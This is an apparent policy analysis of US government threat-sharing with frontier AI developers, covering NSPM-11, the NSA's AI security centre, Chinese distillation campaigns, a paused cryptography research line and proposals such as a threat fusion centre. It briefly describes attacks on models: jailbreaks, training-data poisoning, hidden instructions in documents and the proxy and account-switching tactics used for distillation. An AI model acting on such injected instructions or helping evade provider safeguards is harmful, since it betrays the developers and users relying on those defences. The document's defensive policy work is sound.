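The government kept working with Anthropic on cybersecurity throughout the dispute. In April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies, and news reports cited in the California order said the NSA had begun to use the model.

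On June 12, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic disputed the action. The company said the cause was a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards in some cases but not universally. Anthropic restored both models on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

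Hersman, a former Pentagon official, describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules and had no agreed set of facts. She thinks the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" handling of it damaged trust. Her article is commentary, and the government may have had reasons it could not publish. But other developers may conclude that if they tell the government about a weakness in a model, it could order them to withdraw the model. Hersman therefore wants firewalls that would stop officials from using shared threat information to punish the company that supplied it.

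### How NSPM-11 can end a contract

A week before the withdrawal, on June 5, President Trump had signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security agencies. Section 3(b) of the memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), directs the heads of the Pentagon and other national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It also covers those companies' work as subcontractors.

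One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Another is that companies should not build "ideological bias" into the AI that agencies use. The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern" or specify how many incidents would make one. Agencies may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

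An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year if a relationship is necessary for national security. Possible grounds include testing, urgent operational needs and "threat intelligence sharing". The agency must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

That last ground could keep a channel open between the NSA and a company that has lost its other government work. But the wording doesn't make clear who would have to share intelligence with whom. An agency might grant a waiver because it wants a developer's information about foreign hackers, without promising to send warnings back. The company also has no right to a waiver, since the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

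### Protection that depends on a contract

A company that loses its last Pentagon contract may also lose its place in the government's security programs. It would no longer qualify for the NSA's services as a contract holder, but it might still qualify if it kept nonpublic Pentagon information. It could stay in the DIB Cybersecurity Program only if it still met that program's conditions.

This makes some sense for the hydraulics company, because the programs exist to protect the Pentagon's information and a supplier with no military work eventually has less of it. But an AI developer's weights are just as valuable to foreign spies the day after its contract ends. A developer can also lose its eligibility without any dispute with the Pentagon. Work under the three agreements listed in the July 2025 notice was expected to finish by July 2026, so a developer with no other military work could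 have lost access simply because a $2 million pilot project ended.

Tying the NSA's warnings to a contract also gives the Pentagon more leverage in negotiations, because a developer that relies on them has another reason to accept terms it considers unsafe. So far this pressure is probably weak, because large AI companies can pay for good security and there is little evidence that government warnings prevent many break-ins. It would grow if the government offered help that nobody else could provide, such as intelligence about a planned theft.

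The 2026 designation could make developers more reluctant to report break-ins. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon may exclude a product if "any person" might manipulate how it works. A developer that reports hackers in its training systems is describing something close to that risk. A procurement rule limits how contracting officers may use a reported incident, but it may not cover other transaction agreements.

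Anthropic's experience also suggests that losing a contract doesn't have to end all cooperation. The NSA reportedly began using Mythos weeks after Hegseth's designation, and NSPM-11's separate offer of security support to "willing" companies doesn't mention a contract. But this cooperation lasts only as long as officials want it. A developer that needs reliable warnings would be safer with a written agreement that stays in force if its sales to the Pentagon end.

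## Contractor-style support is offered to AI developers, 2026

In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships that would help "willing" companies secure the country's most advanced AI. The section names only one threat, malicious distillation, which is training a model on an American model's outputs without permission.

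Only the agencies have a duty under section 4(c). A developer may decline, and the section sets no penalty. The agencies can largely choose what to offer, because a partnership "may include" six kinds of support but need not include any particular one. Two NSA briefings a year would probably meet the requirement. The work also depends on funding from Congress.

### The six kinds of support

Shared threat intelligence could be more useful to a developer under section 4(c) than under the Pentagon's older program, which restricts how developers can use warnings on commercial training clusters. The new partnerships are meant to protect AI itself, so the agencies could let OpenAI use a warning wherever it keeps its models. The agencies may also have more to share, since section 4(e) makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. However, that section provides for sharing the findings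 with allies and doesn't mention developers.

In a joint red-team exercise, government and company staff would play the attacker. The memorandum doesn't specify the target. The team might try to make a model reveal secrets or help with a crime, or to break into the network that stores its weights. The NSA should be good at network attacks because it spies on foreign networks. It may be good at testing models too. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models.

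Help with personnel vetting would give a developer information it can't buy. An employer can check an applicant's diplomas and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with foreign spies. Technology companies are at risk from such applicants. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, according to a December headline in Nextgov/FCW. But an agency may be unable to explain its suspicion of an applicant without exposing its source, and the company would then have to decide whether to reject the applicant on evidence it can't see.

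The agencies may also support joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". The memorandum gives no examples, but one might be a chip that runs a model without letting a dishonest technician copy the weights. The NSA could help with this because it knows more than most companies about how spies tamper with hardware.

Data-center security covers buildings as well as networks, and it involves guards, visitors, construction crews and equipment from many suppliers. The older sharing programs deal almost entirely with networks. Developers rent much of their computing power, so the agencies would often have to work with a cloud company as well as the developer.

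The last item, technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", is also undefined. It most likely means the NSA's free contractor services, such as its website filter and network scans. A developer with an active Pentagon contract could probably get those already, so this item matters most to developers without one.

The 120 days ended on October 3. Some help had arrived by early December. The NSA had co-written a public advisory on distillation and said it was working with AI companies against foreign spies. Neither the advisory nor the statement shows which developers have signed partnerships or which of the six kinds of support they receive. The NSA began working with developers before the memorandum, so some of this help might have come without it.

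### The NSA's AI center

NSPM-11 tells the NSA to work through its AI Security Center, which the agency announced in 2023. The center's web page now calls it the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, matching the president's new "Super Intelligence Task Force", which VandeHei reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton will lead. Someone seems to have replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the page, which now credits the NSA with decades of expertise in superintelligence.

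The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that runs the free contractor services. This should make contractor-style support easier to provide, because that office already has unclassified meeting space, standard agreements and working relationships with large cloud companies.

The NSA defines the center's field as protecting these systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model might learn the wrong thing if someone planted false material in its training data. It might do the wrong thing if an attacker hid instructions in a document it was reading, and reveal the wrong thing if a user tricked it into repeating confidential data. The center also aims to prevent the theft of models and of the data and software that developers use to train them.

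To do this, the center looks for and counters weaknesses, partners with industry and outside experts, and develops and promotes good security practices. These aims could cover anything from a published checklist to a team of NSA analysts working alongside a developer's own team.

The center's stated purpose is secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. A model that OpenAI sells to the Pentagon clearly fits that purpose, but one sold only to the public fits less well. The center could probably help with both, because it also has a broader goal of defending the nation's "SI" and section 4(c) isn't limited to military systems.

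### Three other channels

An executive order of June 2, three days before NSPM-11, provided for a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. AI developers would mostly give information to the clearinghouse rather than receive it. For example, if Anthropic's Claude finds a flaw in a widely used web server, the server's makers need to know before criminals find it. Fixing the flaw protects everyone who runs the server, but it protects Claude's weights only if Anthropic runs it too.

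The government also plans an AI-ISAC, a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed it in July 2025, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security and to serve critical infrastructure. Its members might therefore include both the developer that trained a model and a power company that uses it. The power company needs to know how attackers trick models, but it has little use for a warning about spies in a training cluster.

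Developers already have an exchange of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They exchange three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison training data,
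- threats, including the people trying to get unauthorized access to models, their methods and technical indicators,
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to act on its own.

Capabilities of concern have no real equivalent at ND-ISAC, the defense contractors' exchange. Lockheed Martin warns Boeing about hackers, but it doesn't need to warn Boeing about unexpected capabilities in Lockheed's own missiles. AI developers, by contrast, often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a rival training a similar model may soon face the same danger.

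The forum published a progress update on the exchange in February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting that May. In describing the exchange, the forum does not give the number of warnings shared or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. Like ND-ISAC, the exchange probably works best against attacks that one member has already seen.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
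| Section 4(c) partnerships | Government agencies and willing companies | Intelligence on spying, theft and distillation, with practical help |
| Clearinghouse | Companies that find or fix software flaws | Flaws found by AI in any software |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Homeland Security and companies in many industries | Threats to AI systems, including those of ordinary users |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |

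### The distillation advisory

A company can distill a model like Claude without breaking into Anthropic's servers, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The weights never leave the servers, and the only traces may be accounts that look like those of paying customers. Distillation is also a normal research method that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

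Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised in an April 2026 memo that the White House would share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies. He also promised to help the companies coordinate their defenses and develop good practices. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies.

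On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed up with a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It is the government's most detailed public account of the problem, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

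The companies reached the models through the developers' own interfaces and through cloud providers or resellers that hide who is asking. They also used "transfer stations", gray-market proxies that get around the developers' ban on users in China. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk for whole teams to share. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

The developers already knew much of this. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of wide-scale distillation months earlier. Anthropic's February disclosure alone covered about 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Uren. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach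 in a few months, so a developer that looks at accounts one at a time could miss much of a campaign.

The most valuable new information is probably how the Chinese companies used the answers, because a developer sees the questions but not the training that follows. For example, the agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Alibaba wanted better customer service dialogue as well as coding skills. Anthropic could use such details to decide which kinds of requests to watch most closely.

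But some of the details are unreliable. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have combined two periods, or may have meant later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't refute their main accusation, but a developer that searched its records only for those dates would miss part of the campaign. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

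The agencies recommend three actions. The first, which developers can take using their own records, is to look for subscriptions used for far more work than one person could do, new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic had already traced thousands of fraudulent accounts and was presumably doing much of this.

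The agencies also advise developers to give subtly altered answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This is riskier, because if the developer is wrong about an account, an innocent customer gets worse answers without knowing why. It also may not work for long, because the agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated tests for detecting such countermeasures.

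Sharing between companies is the most promising of the three. A transfer station might spread its requests among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several cloud providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. If the companies compared payment details and internet addresses, the pattern could be obvious. The Frontier Model Forum can connect the developers, but the cloud providers would have to take part too.

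The law could limit what AI developers share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't count conduct as a threat if it only violates a consumer service's terms of use. Using fake accounts and hidden proxies probably does more than that, but a cautious lawyer might hesitate to let a developer pass on a list of customers who only shared their subscriptions.

A public advisory is also a poor way to deliver the most useful warning, which is a current list of transfer stations and the accounts they control. The stations' operators would read it and open new accounts the same day. The government would have to send the list privately, and a section 4(c) partnership would be a natural way to do that.

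### The cryptography request

The most important exchange between the NSA and AI developers in 2026 began with a warning from the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the government. VandeHei writes that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in this field. The companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

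According to VandeHei, the news "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks between the administration and the companies begin |
| October | Anthropic reportedly puts its cryptography research on hold |
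| November | Google reportedly brings its own almost to a standstill |
| December 2 | The NSA publicly urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on the research |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down |

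Anonymous sources gave the dates of the pauses in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The December 5 statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they were not enthusiastic about a long pause.

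OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it should determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

The episode was partly a success as threat sharing. The developers gave the government an early warning, and the public got advice it could use without learning how to carry out an attack. The new cryptography doesn't have these weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to it by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the warning took.

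The rules under discussion would go much further than any reporting duty for weapons makers. According to the Reuters story, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see important findings first. Developers would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. A clearance requirement would exclude many foreign researchers, and Reuters considers it the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. Its reporters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

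*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A developer that accepts the NSA's help in guarding an unreleased model may therefore be dealing with an agency that can also delay the model's release.

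The NSA responded to the reports on December 8. It said of the AI companies that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people," according to Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026). The agency said it was working with the companies to defend against this while advancing research that helps national security. It also said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

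The statement confirms that developers face the same kind of spying as weapons makers, but it is weak evidence against the reported pause. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to stop or narrow their cryptography research. Several news organizations had reported the request by then, so the agency probably made it. It may not think that a pause in one sensitive field slows technology in general.

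## Whether the defense-contractor model fits AI developers

Several research groups want the government to offer AI developers the kind of agreements, warnings and free security services that defense contractors get, and some developers have asked for some of these. Critics think these arrangements have served contractors poorly, or that extending them to AI developers would give the government too much control over AI.

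### The case for extending it

Supporters argue that the same foreign intelligence services spy on AI developers and weapons makers, and that a company that can keep out criminals may still be unable to keep out these services. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, applies this argument to models that a company is still testing or using only internally. These are often the company's most capable models, and Chinese hackers could learn what one can do before American officials have heard of it. The article cites the protection of the defense industrial base and an Energy Department program for electricity companies as precedents.

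The government also has information that developers can't collect. OpenAI can see an attack on its own network, but not a foreign intelligence service's plans or budget. An industry expert interviewed for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, thought that government sharing leaned too heavily toward technical data that companies can often get for themselves, and that executives had more use for broad assessments. If executives knew that a foreign service had assigned a hundred people to stealing their weights, they could better judge how many millions to spend to stop it.

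Some of this intelligence will be too secret to share. But agencies have long experience of running secure facilities, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a post from a Georgetown University research center, points out that they can share that expertise without exposing a source. It also warns that it could take years to work out how to protect a model's weights from a state while millions of people use the model. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) gives an example of sharing expertise that already works. Since early 2024, the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons has helped Anthropic assess whether its models pose nuclear risks.

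In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies and for faster security clearances for AI staff. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and to the data centers that hold their weights. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would give the leading role in AI safety to a different agency, the Commerce Department's model-testing center (long called CAISI).

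Supporters can also say that the agreements and services already exist, so nobody has to invent them during a crisis. This is an advantage, but evidence that they prevent break-ins would be a stronger argument, and there is little of it.

### Hersman's fusion center

The most detailed proposal is Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent office where government and AI company staff with security clearances would study classified intelligence alongside the companies' own findings. She would start with biological risks because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are more developed.

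Suppose an intelligence agency learns that scientists in a foreign weapons program plan to ask American models how to make a toxin more stable. The agency can't send OpenAI the intercepted messages, but a cleared OpenAI employee could read them at the center and help write an unclassified description of the questions to look for. OpenAI's engineers, most of whom lack clearances, could then search for such questions and report what they found. The center could ask Google and Anthropic to run the same search.

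AI companies would help write the warnings they receive from the center, whereas DCISE sends contractors finished warnings. This could remedy the lack of context that contractors and other recipients have complained about for years. Companies would send the center suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and evidence of foreign targeting, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law, and companies would help govern it.

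Hersman expects the number of cleared employees to stay small. She would supplement them with one-time briefings for particular people, tear lines, and deadlines for lowering the classification of documents. A cleared employee could still know about a threat and be unable to explain it to the colleague who has to fix the problem.

Supporters disagree about who should run such an exchange. Rosen and Covino would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub, with CAISI contributing what it learns from companies. Mitch and colleagues suggest making one agency the developers' main contact, because their interviewees found the number of government offices confusing. Hersman does not specify where the center should be housed. The choice matters because the agency that runs the exchange would learn a great deal about the companies' weaknesses.

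Her center is designed mainly to stop people from misusing models. It could also pass on a warning that spies plan to steal a model, but developers would still need the practical help that the NSA gives contractors.

### The case against

The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, argues that government clearinghouses don't give companies timely information they can act on. Its main evidence is Homeland Security's automatic indicator feed, which lost most of its participants after 2020. The group prefers the approach of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which companies used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own code without sending the details through a federal office.

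This is a good argument against another mass feed, and perhaps against the government's planned clearinghouse for software flaws. It is a weaker argument against a direct channel between the NSA and a few capable security teams. Anthropic also can't learn from Glasswing that a foreign service has recruited one of its technicians.

The group also objects to state control. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, the government decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers face strong incentives to hand them over for up to 30 days before release. The group fears that officials will use security as a reason to see the companies' algorithms and weights. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shares some of this concern. He calls collaboration vital but warned that a government that gets directly involved tends to want to "adjust the dials", and that this is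 hard to reverse (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

Privacy is a harder problem for AI developers than for contractors. The NSA's website filter may reveal that someone at the hydraulics company visited a cancer clinic's site, but a conversation with Claude may include the person's diagnosis. Hersman's rule against identifiable logs would help, though a prompt that describes an unusual job at a small laboratory can identify its author even without a name. Someone at the AI developer would have to read and edit each prompt before sharing it.

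Another objection is that sharing is simply a weak tool compared with enforced security standards. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Standards for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
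| Voluntary collaboration, including threat sharing | Low | Low | Low |

These judgments are based on interviews and on security rules in other industries, such as nuclear power and health care, not on measurements of thefts prevented. The order is still plausible, because a warning helps only a company that can act on it, while a good standard also protects against attackers nobody has warned about.

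The Pentagon's trouble with certification is weak evidence against standards for AI developers, because its main causes, high costs and too few assessors, would hardly affect half a dozen wealthy companies. The more likely difficulty is deciding what to assess. Mitch and colleagues checked 126 recommended measures against existing security standards and found that several of the most important had no detailed standard. One was confidential computing, which keeps model weights hidden even while a chip is using them.

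The government could also do both. Standards would set the minimum, and intelligence would help a company decide what to do beyond it.

### Five differences

| | Defense contractors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 or more | A handful |
| What spies want | Documents spread across many companies | Weights, which fit in one large file, and research ideas |
| Security staff | Often none at small suppliers | Large, specialized teams |
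| Workforce | Mostly US citizens | International |
| Government's role | Customer | Customer, tester and judge of which models are "covered" |

There are so few AI developers that the NSA could telephone all of them in an afternoon, and their security chiefs can get to know each other. But with so few, anonymity would barely work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists six members in its exchange (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A warning that mentioned the type of chip in the victim's cluster might narrow the list to one or two. Developers would do better to follow ND-ISAC's usual practice of naming the source.

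A missing member also matters more among AI developers than among defense contractors. Only 1.6 percent of eligible contractors belong to the Pentagon's program, but it can still protect some important designs. If one leading AI developer has weak security and stays out of an exchange, spies may be able to steal a model from it that is comparable to the members' models. The forum's list doesn't include xAI, though it plans to invite other developers.

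Developers also have small suppliers, which are more like the hydraulics company than like Google. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. Much of that data could probably help train advanced models. The NSA's free filter and scans might help companies like Mercor more than they would help the developers.

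Weights are easier to guard than drawings in one respect, because few people at a developer need to copy a complete set of weights, while engineers at thousands of suppliers need to open drawings every day. But losing the weights would be far worse, because a thief with enough computing power could run the model immediately, whereas a stolen drawing of one fitting isn't enough to build the aircraft.

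AI developers have large security teams, so they are in much the same position as the contractors in the 2011 trial, who learned little from the NSA's signatures. The developers probably need few additional domain names, but they have analysts to work on secret context and could make better use of it than the hydraulics company could.

The Pentagon lets only US citizens see its warnings. This may exclude a few employees at a parts maker, but at an AI developer it could exclude the person who wrote the software that hackers are attacking.

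Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI developer shares its problems with a government that also examines its unreleased products. The Pentagon can stop buying from the hydraulics company, but it doesn't decide whether the company may sell fittings to farmers. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, every major US developer takes part in voluntary testing, and some hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks. After the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a developer may wonder whether asking the government for help will delay its next release.

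The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that could reduce this conflict. Federally sponsored research centers such as MITRE would assess the models, and cleared agencies would make the final decision. The centers have no financial stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work. The proposal would take more time and money, and the agencies would still hold the power that worries developers.

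### Three attacks

The contractor services would help very unevenly, depending on how the spies went about it.

| Contractor service | Hackers copy the weights | A recruited insider | Distillation through paid accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website filter | Some help | Little | None |
| Network scans and penetration tests | Much | Some, if the testers play an employee | None |
| Secret intelligence | Much, if an agency knows of the plan | Much, if an agency knows the name | Some |
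| Incident reports | Can warn other developers | Can warn other developers | Little, since there is no break-in |
| Exchange among companies | Helps the next target | Little | Much |

Suppose hackers trick an engineer at an AI developer into opening an infected file. They steal the engineer's login, explore the network for three weeks and find a server that holds a new model's weights. Then they begin copying the weights to a rented computer in Ohio.

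The NSA's website filter might stop the infected program from contacting its owners if the program uses a domain on the filter's list. The filter would not stop anyone from using the stolen login, and it might not recognize the rented computer. A scan could have found a forgotten remote login page beforehand.

A long test by government hackers would probably help more. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month test of a federal agency, in which a team from CISA imitated a foreign state. Private tests typically last two or three months. Government testers can also copy the methods that intelligence agencies see foreign hackers using. But CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and the Pentagon's teams are already in high demand.

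A developer can also use the size of the file as a defense. Toner puts it at several terabytes for a leading model. A thief could copy a three-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven hours. If the developer limits the server's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 28 days, and someone has a good chance of noticing. None of the contractor programs provides such a limit. The NSA could help by testing whether hackers can get around the limit.

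**A recruited insider.** In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips, in 2022 and 2023. Toner calls this the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

A filter or scan does little against someone whose job already gives them access to the files. Most of the defense sector's protection against insiders comes from security clearances, not the threat-sharing programs. Investigators examine a person's history, then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism records. If a foreign intelligence service approached a technician with large gambling debts, these checks might alert the employer to the debts.

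Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to give developers similar help:

- The government could grant clearances to people in sensitive jobs, but only to US citizens.
- It could run selected checks without granting a clearance. This could cover foreign employees, but would need new legal authority.
- It could compare names with security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed.

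Chemical plants once used a similar screening program, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Screening databases can contain outdated or incomplete records, and an applicant who fails might never learn why. The government could help most by warning a developer that a foreign service was paying a particular employee, if an agency knew this and could disclose it.

Some secrets are almost impossible to protect through vetting. Toner notes that a valuable research insight may fit in one sentence, and that researchers carry such insights from one employer to the next.

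In **distillation through paid accounts**, the attackers are customers. There is no network vulnerability for scans to find, and a website filter on the developer's own computers would not affect the attack.

Of the contractors' practices, sharing information among companies helps AI developers most. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about suspected distillers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The government can add intelligence about who is behind the accounts the suspects use.

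Distillation is also the least complete form of theft. Toner notes that it can't reproduce a whole model and replaces only some of the training steps. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies stay close behind American ones. She recommends measures that also work against other threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Her advice is sensible because NSPM-11 names only distillation as a threat, and an agency that followed it narrowly might neglect the theft of model weights.

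### Clearances

Classified briefings require people with security clearances and secure rooms, and newer AI companies may have few of either. Faster clearances would help American employees but not foreign researchers, and the agency that processes clearances already has a backlog. Rosen and Covino also want a reserve corps of cleared experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, but this would help the government more than it would help developers defend themselves day to day.

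Tear lines are therefore the most important fix. If an agency writes two releasable sentences about how hackers plan to reach a training cluster, a Canadian engineer can act on them the same day. A cleared colleague can check that they preserve the important points. But for a warning about a particular employee, a small cleared group may be the right audience.

### Antitrust

AI developers are competitors, so their lawyers worry that cooperation could look like a cartel. The Internet Governance Project calls this barrier a myth for technical threat information. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) distinguished properly designed exchanges of such information from discussions of prices or output. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange also suggests that the law allows considerable sharing. Its members may use what they receive only for listed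 safety and security purposes. They have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *Progress Update*.

Agreeing to act together carries more antitrust risk than sharing information. If OpenAI tells Google about a suspicious reseller and Google decides for itself to close the reseller's account, the risk is small. If all the developers agree to refuse a reseller that has also been undercutting their prices, the agreement could look like a boycott.

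*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier that year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

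AI companies have since complicated the matter with a much broader request, for an exemption that would let them agree to slow down development. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes the exemption. Antitrust law normally examines agreements about when to release products, not the sharing of a list of hijacked accounts.

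Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Updated guidance from the two agencies would probably be enough for threat sharing alone, though a narrow law would reassure more lawyers. Hersman's center could further reduce the antitrust risk by combining companies' anonymized data itself, so competitors would never see each other's records.

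### Export controls

Export controls may be the harder legal problem. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a model can explain an unpublished step in making a nerve agent. Google should check whether its own model can do the same. But the explanation may be controlled weapons information, and US rules can treat showing it to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. Hersman notes that a company that sends the explanation risks civil penalties and criminal liability, so it is safer for the company not to share it.

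She suggests a formal center with clear rules about who may receive such findings, and a legal safe harbor for companies that follow them. Congress might have to create the safe harbor. The 2015 sharing Act offers a model, but it mainly protects the exchange of indicators and defensive measures, and a recipe for a nerve agent is neither. In the meantime, Anthropic could warn Google about the type of question that worked without sending the answer.

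### What to keep, what to change and what would settle it

AI developers could adopt several parts of the contractor model almost unchanged, including written agreements that limit how each side uses information, ND-ISAC's named warnings, tear lines, government penetration tests, and direct conversations between analysts. The NSA's website filter and scans also suit developers' smaller suppliers.

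The first change needed is to base eligibility on whether a company has something spies want, rather than on a Pentagon contract that can end in a dispute, as Anthropic's did. Companies also need permission to use the warnings they receive on every system that holds important weights. If the government wants prompt reports of stolen weights, it has to require them expressly, because the existing reporting duty probably doesn't cover commercial models. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably asks that taking part in voluntary sharing not by itself trigger a duty to report.

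The agency that receives a developer's reports should also be required to withhold them from officials who test models, award contracts or write rules. An exception for immediate danger to the public would be sensible, but companies should know in advance what qualifies. Another mass feed of threat indicators is not worth building for companies with security teams this large.

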